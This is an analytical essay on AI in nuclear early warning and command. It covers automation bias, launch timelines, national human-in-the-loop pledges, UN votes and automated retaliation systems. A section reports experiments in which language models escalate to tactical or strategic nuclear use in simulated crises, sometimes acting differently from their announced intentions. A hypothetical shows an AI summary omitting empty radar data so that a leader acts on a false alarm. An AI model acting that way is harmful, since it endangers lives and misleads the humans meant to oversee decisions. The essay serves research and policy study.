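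Explanations can make an AI's mistakes more harmful. In a study of AI-assisted medical diagnosis reported by Digital Health Insights, explanations from a language model raised participants' accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the AI's answer alone. At those rates, advice with explanations does more good than harm only if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. Alarms for very rare events are right far less often than that, so explanations would mostly make false alarms more convincing. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, apparently about the same study, reports that clinicians resisted wrong advice better than non-experts and did best when they saw only the AI's prediction.

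The same report supports asking people to judge for themselves first, because participants relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. Judging first does not fully prevent overreliance, since everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before receiving advice and some still abandoned correct answers. It also takes time and requires evidence that people can assess themselves, so a warning officer would need to see the infrared and radar data before the software's label.

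Training on known errors is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker. After 2003 the Army added cases like the two shoot-downs to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Training on past errors may not prepare people for new ones. In Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), researchers conclude that accurate AI and a brief training course are not enough. They want organisations to test people and algorithms together, including with algorithms that perform badly.

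Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, propose adding friction through tools that make operators reflect on an output and consider reasons to doubt it. This is still only a proposal. It could help with a turbine diagnosis that can wait an hour, but the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had only about a minute, which left little time to reflect.

### When a human check adds real protection

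Bayes' rule applies to a reviewer as it does to a sensor. Suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, and a reviewer approves 95% of real alarms and 10% of false ones. The reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that the alarm is real by 9.5, which raises the chance to about 9%. If the reviewer approves every alarm, the chance stays at 1% and the review only adds delay.

A reviewer who sees only the software's output can reject it if it is absurd, as the random numbers on the screens were in June 1980, or implausible, as an attack with five missiles seemed to Petrov. To catch a plausible error, the reviewer usually needs separate evidence, such as raw data from another sensor. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a wrong classification, no identification signal and no wider view of the airspace, so even a very careful crew might have fired.

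People checking a system's output also need enough time to obtain that evidence and understand it. General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of the Patriot crews after the shoot-downs, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at staying vigilant through long uneventful periods, and the crews must spend part of that minute working out what is happening. Power plant staff can often take hours to examine a doubtful pump reading, so their checks are more useful.

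Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to say no without fear of punishment for a reasonable mistake. A procedure that treats silence as consent, as Patriot's automatic mode does, takes away much of that authority. But a procedure that is too strict can prevent a justified response. After the second shoot-down, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to get approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of service, though luckily Iraq had no more missiles to fire.

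## From a false warning to a retaliatory strike, step by step

An American president who receives a false warning of a nuclear attack may have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Blair's 2018 paper, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes the procedure and gives timings for most of its steps. The military does not confirm all of these timings. Blair was a Princeton researcher who co-founded Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons.

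### The clock

A missile from the other side of the world takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine stationed nearby takes about 15. Suppose that during a tense week a warning centre's software reports incoming missiles, although nobody has launched any. The cause might be a misclassified object, test data or a faulty chip.

In the table, the flight times, the three-minute assessment, the 30-second briefing and the five minutes needed to launch missiles from silos come from Blair. The one minute for the first satellite report and the three minutes to connect the president are assumptions.

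| Minutes after the supposed launch | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| First satellite report | 1 | 1 |
| Preliminary assessment ends | 4 | 4 |
| President joins the conference call | 7 | 7 |
| Briefing ends | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Last chance to order a launch before impact | 25 | 10 |
| Warheads due to land | 30 | 15 |
| **Time left to decide** | **17.5** | **2.5** |

A longer briefing would leave less time. Blair writes that in some high-threat situations the president may have to decide within six minutes.

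Hypersonic glide weapons could further shorten the time for a decision. Peter W. Singer, who writes on military technology, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that they cut it to single-digit minutes. They can manoeuvre around sensors and so get closer before detection than ballistic missiles can, though they are not much faster. Infrared satellites should still detect the rocket that launches such a weapon, so the main effect would be to delay confirmation by radar.

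### Assessment: minutes 1 to 4

Warning crews have three minutes from the first reports to judge whether North America is under attack. They make such judgements every day, often about civilian or test launches. Their main protection against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, which means checking satellite warnings against radar, but a radar cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon. The first assessment of a land-based attack may therefore depend on satellites alone. Crews are more likely to recognise a false alarm some minutes later, when the radars should be tracking missiles and are not. That evidence can arrive before the deadline if there are 30 minutes in total, but it may come too late if there are only 15.

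AI could help by speeding up this step. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that faster detection might give a president more time for a prudent decision. Saving two minutes would lengthen the decision time by about a tenth for an attack with land-based missiles and by four-fifths for an attack from a submarine. Software could also show when each radar should detect the missiles, which would help the crew notice a missing track. But if a model combined all the sensor data into a single score, the crew might not notice that a radar had detected nothing.

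### The conference call: minutes 4 to 7

The call gives senior advisers a chance to question the warning, but they may not be on it. Blair reports that in exercises and in real incidents, including North Korean launches, key advisers often did not get word in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command, whose role is to explain the nuclear options.

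False alarms are also more likely to reach the president than they once were. According to Blair, even the most serious American false alarms of the Cold War never did, but presidents have since received several warnings of ambiguous threats. More countries now test missiles, and Strategic Command tries to start the procedure before anyone has confirmed an attack, sometimes before a missile has left the ground. Starting early gives the president more time but weaker evidence. Vaddi is more confident in the system as a whole and thinks false alarms like those of the past are now much less likely, though still possible.

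AI could make the call more useful by showing every participant the same sensor evidence, provided its summary included any doubts about that evidence. Vaddi mentions the fear that an adversary could plant fake information in decision-support software. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official in the same discussion, replies that AI can also help detect fakes.

### Options and order: from minute 7

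The president sees a one-page chart of the main options. A planned option takes minutes to carry out, while a new one takes hours or days, so time pressure favours the plans already on the chart. The president can still choose to wait, which is the last real protection against a false alarm. Others on the call can argue against a launch, but the president does not need anyone's consent.

If the president orders a strike, the Pentagon's war room checks a code to confirm that the order came from the president. This check doesn't establish whether the reported attack is real. The order goes out within a couple of minutes, and as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the president's decision. Strategic Command could try to cancel the order, but Blair thinks it would almost certainly be too late.

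Vaddi suggests that AI could recommend options, for example by identifying targets that other weapons have already destroyed. Such a tool would be suited to a war that has already begun. In a false alarm, a ranked list of strikes would distract the president from the option of waiting. A more useful display would show how long the president can safely wait and which radar reports are due in that time.

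### Launch under attack

All these deadlines exist because the United States keeps the option to launch under attack, which means firing after sensors indicate an attack but before the warheads land. It keeps this option so that it can launch its silo-based missiles before an enemy destroys them, and send the order while the command system still works.

Launching under attack is dangerous in a false alarm because it means retaliating before anyone can see whether missiles land, which is the only test that doesn't depend on sensors or software. If the president waited until minute 30, nothing would explode, and everyone would know the warning was false.

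In principle, American forces could absorb a first strike and then retaliate. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said the military never accepted this in practice and built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Blair calls this pressure "jamming" the president. President Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launching on warning, but Blair says exercises still put presidents under the same pressure.

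McGuire accepts that the decision would involve a few very stressful minutes but thinks the system can handle it, partly because planners have prepared for an attack that kills the leadership. But if those preparations would work, they also weaken the argument for hurrying.

American missile submarines can wait months for orders, which makes delay much less risky. AI could undermine this advantage by making the submarines easier to find, even if it plays no part in the warning. McGuire doubts that navies can count on hiding large submarines over the next five to ten years, because AI can pick out increasingly faint signals in sensor data. Vaddi does not think such detection is close. A president who feared losing the submarines would have a stronger reason to launch the silo-based missiles quickly.

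### China's early-warning counterstrike

China appears to be moving towards a similar posture with fewer procedural checks. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a Jamestown Foundation article, Richter and Tom (2026) cite a Pentagon assessment that Chinese radars and infrared satellites are meant to allow an "early warning counterstrike", in which China would fire back before the first enemy warhead exploded.

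Dual phenomenology needs these two kinds of sensor, but Richter and Tom judge that China probably has no rule requiring both to agree. A 2020 Chinese military textbook stresses rapid response and says very little about false alarms. An analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, published in 2018, found that the writers worried mainly about missing an attack. Researchers linked to the Chinese military have also worked on machine learning that combines data from several sensors into one assessment. In the scenario above, a Chinese commander might then see a single high score, while an American crew would see a satellite report and an empty radar screen.

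Most of this evidence is indirect. Richter and Tom say they cannot judge with high confidence, and sensor fusion does not by itself rule out a requirement for two sources. They would change their view if fused results turned out to be only advisory, if each kind of sensor had its own algorithm, or if Chinese leaders began to discuss false alarms in public. They found few such signs, but China publishes so little about its nuclear command that the lack of signs is weak evidence.

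A 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation, and Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have done so. They expect China to look for technical remedies, including AI that separates real alarms from false ones, because procedural checks take time. American practice could also become more like China's, since the Pentagon now wants software that merges radar, satellite and intelligence data.

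### Acting on a forecast

An alarm can also start with a prediction, before any sensor detects a launch. American planners use "left of launch" for measures that stop a missile before it takes off, such as cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the military is increasingly adding AI to the systems that predict launches.

One supplier, Rhombus Power, has a $200 million US Air Force contract for decision software. Its product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. The other 7,000 were wrong, an average of 19 a day. These totals don't show how well the software would predict a nuclear attack. Suppose it correctly predicted 78% of attacks and wrongly predicted one in 22% of the cases where none was coming. A prediction of attack would then multiply the odds of one by about 3.6, raising the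 probability from 0.1% to only 0.36%.

Radar cannot check a forecast, because no missiles are in the air to detect. If leaders act on a wrong forecast by striking the other side's launchers, they start a real attack in response to a false alarm. A forecast could also make a later false alarm more convincing. Warning staff might count it as a second source, as Blair says NORAD once did with intelligence, and so take a wrong forecast as confirmation of a false satellite report.

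Good forecasting software could instead help to calm a crisis. Officials at Rhombus say their company's software helped to calm a clash between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases, which might have looked like nuclear preparations, was harmless.

### Two systems reacting to each other

Precautions taken during a false alarm can look like preparations for an attack, as when American crews started aircraft engines and took off in 1979 and 1980. If Russian software classified such moves as a threat, Russia might put its own forces on alert. American sensors would then detect real Russian activity, which would seem to support the original false warning.

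A simple sum shows when such a loop dies out. Suppose that each step up in readiness by one side makes the other take g steps. The total number of steps after the first false alarm is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g), if g is less than 1

If g is 0.5, the first step leads to a total of two steps, including itself, and if g is 0.9, the total is ten. If g is 1 or more, the alerts continue until someone intervenes or the forces reach full readiness. A model that recognised routine precautions would lower g, while one tuned to catch every sign of attack would raise it. Automation would also speed up each round, leaving leaders less time to telephone each other.

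Singer expects opposing military AI systems to first meet in a real confrontation, because states keep their capabilities secret. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information could together cause escalation without any AI deciding to start a war. The crisis might also begin with a regional war that draws in the great powers, a risk Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They argue that this did not happen during the Cold War partly because leaders had hours to decide, and warn that AI could shorten that time, although it might also improve crisis management.

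These are arguments about what could happen. None of the three works documents a case in which two AI warning systems triggered each other, or explains how a false alarm in a power plant or submarine reactor could lead to military escalation.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, behave when they advise or play the leaders of nuclear-armed states. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames between invented countries, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Models of that period included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated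 war scenarios* (2026).

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, reports the best-known recent experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from its announced intention. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

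In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, the models threatened strategic nuclear strikes. They reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of simulated accidents.

GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all those with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The result is still worrying for anyone who would consult a model when they have ten minutes to decide.

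The simulated accidents are the part of the experiment closest to a false alarm. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming more severe than the model intended, and the opponent saw the result without knowing it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions in general.

The rules help explain these results. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so escalating was a good way to win. Payne did not have people play the same games for comparison.

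In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of single questions. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

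The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The average share was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

The difference between 2% of answers and 95% of games is smaller than it looks because Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The scoring rules, the deadlines and each side's reactions to the other may account for much of the remaining difference.

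For decision support, the models' inconsistency is at least as troubling as their aggression. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A president's staff who asked a model only once would not know whether it would give the same kind of answer again.

Even the language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. Five models launched in most runs whatever the language. The game was very artificial, since the opponent had no nuclear weapons and a launch always won.

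None of these experiments can show how likely a nuclear war is, because no state is known to let a language model decide on one, and Payne writes that nobody proposes it. They were also not designed to test whether a model can recognise a false missile warning. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the options in their experiment did not include asking for more information, which an adviser should do first when a warning is in doubt.

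### Would people start the war anyway?

In his article, Singer objects to the attention such experiments receive. He argues that people, not AI, will start any nuclear war, because no leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life or follow its advice against their own judgement. Authoritarian rulers, in his view, would be even less willing to share that power. He adds that militaries have little need for AI in launch decisions, since most nuclear targets are large and planners choose them in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

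*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses more doubt that every nuclear power would refrain from automating launch decisions. It cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind.

A stronger reply is that even if a person makes the decision, AI may shape the information behind it. Jensen and colleagues note that language models may influence the assessments and options that reach decision-makers. In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018), a RAND researcher similarly said that AI might make leaders believe they will lose if they hesitate, which would make war more likely even with people nominally in control.

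Singer agrees with much of this. He thinks AI is already raising the risk of war through arms races, misjudgement and faster weapons, and he wants governments to focus on limiting hypersonic missiles and other weapons that shorten decision time. But he also trusts leaders' own judgement, which is less reliable in a false alarm. A president can weigh the politics of a nuclear strike without a computer's help, but cannot personally observe whether missiles are in flight. Limits on hypersonic weapons could give the president more time, but that would help little if the software's summary left out that the radars had detected nothing.

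## What human-in-the-loop commitments on nuclear weapons require

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, but their commitments differ. Some cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the information behind that decision, which would include the output of an AI model in a warning system. The Arms Control Association, which collects these statements, lists none from Israel or North Korea.

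### The texts compared

The commitments differ mainly in whether they cover "informing" and "executing" a decision or only the decision itself. Informing a decision includes everything that happens before a leader decides, from a satellite's first reading to the briefing. Executing it includes everything afterwards, such as authenticating the order and launching the missiles.

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest commitment in August 2022, in a paper for the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

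| Text | What people must control | Covers the information behind the decision? | Binding? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and French paper, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Yes | No | No |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same actions, with a human "in the loop" | Yes | No | No |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No | No |
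| Section 1638, US defence act for 2025 | Execution of the president's decisions | Not in its clause on human action | A law, but only a statement of policy | Congress could, in part |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes, but less precisely | No | No |
| Russian report to the same conference | "Decisive role" for people in the nuclear field | Unclear | No | No |
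| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Weapons systems, with people ultimately responsible | Unclear | No | No |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | No | No | No |
| Pakistani statement to the UN | Decisions on nuclear use, with "meaningful" control | Unclear | No | No |

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 report promises one "for informing and executing" them. The earlier wording requires a person at every critical step, while under the newer wording a single person somewhere in the process might be enough. An advantage of the newer wording is that officials can't exempt a step by calling it non-critical. The change may be only an edit, and the Arms Control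 Association treats the report as reaffirming the earlier policy.

Neither nuclear-armed states nor others have specified which actions count as critical, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 report by Su, Wan and colleagues from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

In section 1638, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's nuclear orders. A positive action is something a person has to do, so a launch system that fired unless someone stopped it would conflict with this policy. But the clause sets no penalty, and it covers what happens after the president has decided.

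The Arms Control Association's list, last reviewed in July 2026, includes no later American law on the subject. In 2023, members of Congress introduced a stricter bill to bar using federal money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system". It did not become law, and it too dealt with launching weapons, not with missile warning.

China's white paper says that people must take ultimate responsibility and control all relevant weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions". This addresses the danger of a weapon firing without an order. It offers little protection against a strike ordered because of a false alarm, since the leader who orders the strike has authorised it.

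Russia and India had no clear official position when Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025, but both have since taken one. Russia told the NPT conference that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. That field could include early warning, but Russia doesn't specify. The commander of its land-based missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, had earlier called it "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the military had not yet fully studied the technology. His objection applies to today's AI and could lapse as the technology improves.

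India's foreign secretary promised in February 2026 that decisions on the country's own nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". In October an Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, told a UN committee that people "should" take the decision, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. He was stating a principle for all countries. He added that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", a remark that covers slightly more than the launch decision.

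### A free decision based on a filtered warning

Suppose an American satellite picks up sunlight reflected off clouds. An AI model combines the infrared and radar data into one report, which reads "missile attack, high confidence" but omits that the radars have found nothing. An officer reads the report and passes it on. The president joins the conference call, hears the options and orders a strike without asking any machine for advice. Military crews then carry out the order by hand.

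This would satisfy both the Biden and Xi statement and India's standard, because a human made the decision. It would meet section 1638's requirement for human action, because people executed the order. It would probably meet China's standard as well, since people controlled the weapons and bore the responsibility. A British prime minister who made the same mistake would also have kept the promise of "human political control" of nuclear weapons in Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022.

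The 2022 three-country paper and the two American texts that mention "informing" are harder to satisfy. Leaving the empty radar screens out of the report was surely critical to informing the president, and no person chose to do it. The US government could answer that an officer read the report before it went further, so a human was in the loop. That answer is weaker against the three-country paper, which promises human control as well as involvement, because the officer could not control a choice that the report did not show.

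Russia's standard is difficult to apply because the president's judgement did play the decisive role, but it was wrong. How Pakistan's statement applies depends on whether control can be "meaningful" when the information is false. Pakistan has also endorsed the broader *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, as have the United States, Britain and France. The *Blueprint* repeats the 2022 language about informing and executing decisions.

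If the same officer had ten minutes, the raw radar data and the authority to hold the report back, the arrangement might satisfy even a strict reader of the 2022 paper. The AI model would be exactly the same. Compliance therefore depends on the procedures around the model, which none of these texts describes. (Experiments on automation bias suggest that such procedures make a real difference.)

Governments that promise to keep a human in the loop must mean something less strict than having people perform every critical step themselves. Computers were already filtering radar echoes at Thule in 1960, so the strict reading would put existing warning systems in breach and rule out software that removes false tracks. The promise might instead require a person to review the results, but governments have not said what the review should involve.

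Strategic Command already relies on AI to interpret data. Its commander, Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission (cited in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). He was describing the analysis of large data streams in general, not missile warning in particular. An article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, lists the missile-attack warning system among the areas where Russia's armed forces use AI or plan to.

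### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Much of the vocabulary comes from the talks on lethal autonomous weapons that countries have held at the UN since 2014. According to a 2024 UN report, participating states thought people should have enough information about what a system can do and the situation it is in. They also thought people should be able to use their own judgement, limit the system's tasks and targets, change its mission and switch it off. By that standard, the officer in the example lacked control from the start because they had too little information.

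In a comment to the UN in December 2024, Russia accepted human control as "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it. It raised the same objection to "forms and degree of human involvement" and to terms such as "reliability" and "explainability".

Russia is right that "meaningful" is vague, since two governments could both accept the word and then disagree about whether thirty seconds is enough to check an alarm. But Russia's own phrase, a "decisive role", has no agreed test either. If Russia's concern were only vagueness, it could propose definitions. Su and colleagues report that some observers think Russia also wants to stay free to seek a military advantage.

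Western governments also resist a fixed standard. Britain says the right degree of human involvement depends on the weapon, its surroundings and how the military uses it. The United States mostly avoids the word "control" for conventional weapons and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It argues that "in the loop" wrongly suggests someone steers a weapon all the way to impact. It accepts the phrase for nuclear weapons and sets a higher standard for them.

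This double standard is awkward for missile warning because a track filter built to the lower standard for conventional defence could also inform a nuclear decision.

States define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently. According to Su and colleagues, the American definition ranges from situational awareness to force management, while in China the term refers mainly to command and control software. A commitment about NC3 might therefore cover early warning in one country but not in the other.

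In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The text may help with weapons that choose their own targets, but it would not settle how much control people need over software that only reports an attack.

### Votes at the UN and the failed NPT conference

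On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, a non-binding text proposed by Mexico. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 states voted for it, 9 against and 44 abstained. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, for as long as nuclear weapons exist. It also urged the nuclear states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

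Six of the nine states that voted against the resolution have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it. The United States, Britain and France had promised human control three years earlier, so their votes can't simply mean that they reject it, but they did refuse to let the Assembly demand it of them.

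Some other governments thought the text was poorly balanced. In the committee debate, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it had abstained because the resolution should weigh the opportunities of AI against its risks. Switzerland voted in favour but wanted more on how AI might reduce the danger of nuclear war. It also thought one paragraph might overstate the risk by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The Swiss objection is fair, since the error in the example above does damage only because a president acts on it. But a text that covered only direct causes could easily miss this problem. Egypt also voted in favour, but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition without winning over the nuclear states.

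In 2024 the United States supported a broader UN resolution on military AI, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one, which passed by 167 votes to 5. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States said the text might lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

The NPT conference could have turned the national promises into a common one, since all five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty take part. It ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome, the third such failure in a row according to Kimball. The promises in the American and Russian reports therefore remain national, as does France's, which refers back to the 2022 paper. *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that a UN committee text of October 2026 recorded the conference's failure.

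Non-nuclear states have sometimes blocked human-in-the-loop language. A 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI contained the 2022 promise almost word for word, but the final version left it out. Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear states had questioned the principle, and that some privately worried about appearing to accept nuclear use as long as a human ordered it. The dispute was about whether nuclear weapons are legitimate, and few people objected to human control itself.

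The latest appeal came on 4 December 2026 from a conference of the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and named early warning among the systems in which AI could increase the risk. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). The declaration is clearer about early warning than most of the nuclear states' own statements, but the governments that issued it have no such systems of their own to change.

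### Checking a promise about software

Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that even if every nuclear state promised to keep a human in the loop, there would be no simple way to verify those promises. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether an officer reviewed an AI model's output before it reached a president. A government that opened its warning software to inspection would also help an enemy find ways to deceive that software.

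Partial checks are possible. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and that independent auditors examine their practices. Kimball reports that, as of September 2026, the nuclear states had held no sustained talks on how to carry out their promises.

Saltini and Pan want states to change their commitments by agreeing on a maximum risk of accidental launch, for example less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year, and letting each state decide how to stay below it. The idea comes from civil reactor safety. Analysts would list the ways an accident could begin and estimate how often each safeguard would fail.

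Suppose that a model invents a threat once a year. Other systems fail to correct 1 in 100 such errors, officers fail to catch 1 in 100 of those that remain, and leaders act on 1 in 10 of the rest. If those chances are independent, the yearly risk is

1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. That is 100 times above the proposed limit, although people were in the loop at two separate stages. (The figures are illustrative.) The calculation shows why a promise of human involvement is not the same as a promise of safety.

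It is far from clear that anyone could calculate the real figure. Civil regulators cannot yet calculate one for AI components, and the chance that a leader would act on a false alarm is even less certain. Saltini and Pan accept that the task may be impossible but argue that failure would still be useful, because it would show how little the existing promises guarantee. That seems right, though it makes the proposal more useful as a test of today's arrangements than as a treaty limit that one state could hold another to.

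### The logic of Perimeter

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic retaliation system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not contact the country's leaders, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer who operated it. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike had killed the leadership.

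Perimeter could in principle have made a false alarm less dangerous. Leaders who fear dying before ordering retaliation have a reason to launch on the first warning. If retaliation is assured even if they are killed, they can wait to see whether any warheads explode.

That benefit comes with a new risk, because a natural disaster that disturbed the sensors and cut the communication lines might produce both conditions Perimeter relied on, signs of an attack and a loss of contact. The officer would then have to decide alone, unable to call Moscow when a call would be most useful.

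Perimeter also shows how weak a "human in the loop" requirement can be. An officer still had to launch the missiles, but the machine determined when that officer gained the power to do so. This is hard to reconcile with Russia's current promise of strict oversight by its highest leaders, unless their decision to activate the system in advance counts as oversight.

Schwartz and Horowitz cite two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs a similar "dead hand" system to deter an attack. The argument is strongest for a state that has good reason to fear for its leadership. It is weaker for a state whose submarines can wait for orders, although someone with the authority to give those orders must still be alive.

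### Could automation make a threat more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz describe a more aggressive use of automation, in which a leader might make a nuclear threat more convincing by letting a machine decide whether to carry it out. A threat against another nuclear power is usually hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation. That risk would not affect a computer's decision unless someone programmed the computer to account for it.

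The reasoning can be put in numbers. Let p be the chance that intervening in a war triggers a nuclear strike, L the harm from that strike, and V the harm from staying out. A government that weighs only these two harms should back down when

p × L > V

If the strike would be 100 times worse than staying out, the government should back down once p, the chance of the strike, exceeds 1%. A human leader's threat might fail because the chance of a strike is only 0.5%, while an automated threat might raise that chance to 2% and succeed.

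To test this, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that the strike would follow automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention. The others read that people would control it.

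Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat when it was automated. Members of parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, but on average they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation made the politicians less certain of the risk, which led some of them to be cautious.

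The result for the public is fairly solid, but the one for politicians is much less so. If about 50 politicians read each version and gave yes-or-no answers, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of almost 20 points, so a nine-point difference could easily be chance. A survey also can't reproduce the advice, intelligence and pressure of a real crisis.

### Replies to the case for automation

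A false alarm would make an automated system attack a country that had complied with the threat. If a launch system acted on the earlier illustrative sensor alone, with its one false alarm in 10,000 hours, the chance of at least one false alarm during a 30-day crisis (720 hours) would be about 7%. Requiring two such sensors to agree would reduce this to about 0.07% if they shared 1% of their false alarms, which is still a large risk to accept for the sake of a threat. Such a mistake would also weaken the threat, because countries have reason to give in only if doing so keeps them safe.

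An automated threat to launch is convincing because nobody can stop the launch, even if it is a mistake. Adding a person who could stop it would solve much of this problem, but would also restore the doubt about whether the launch would happen, which automation was supposed to remove.

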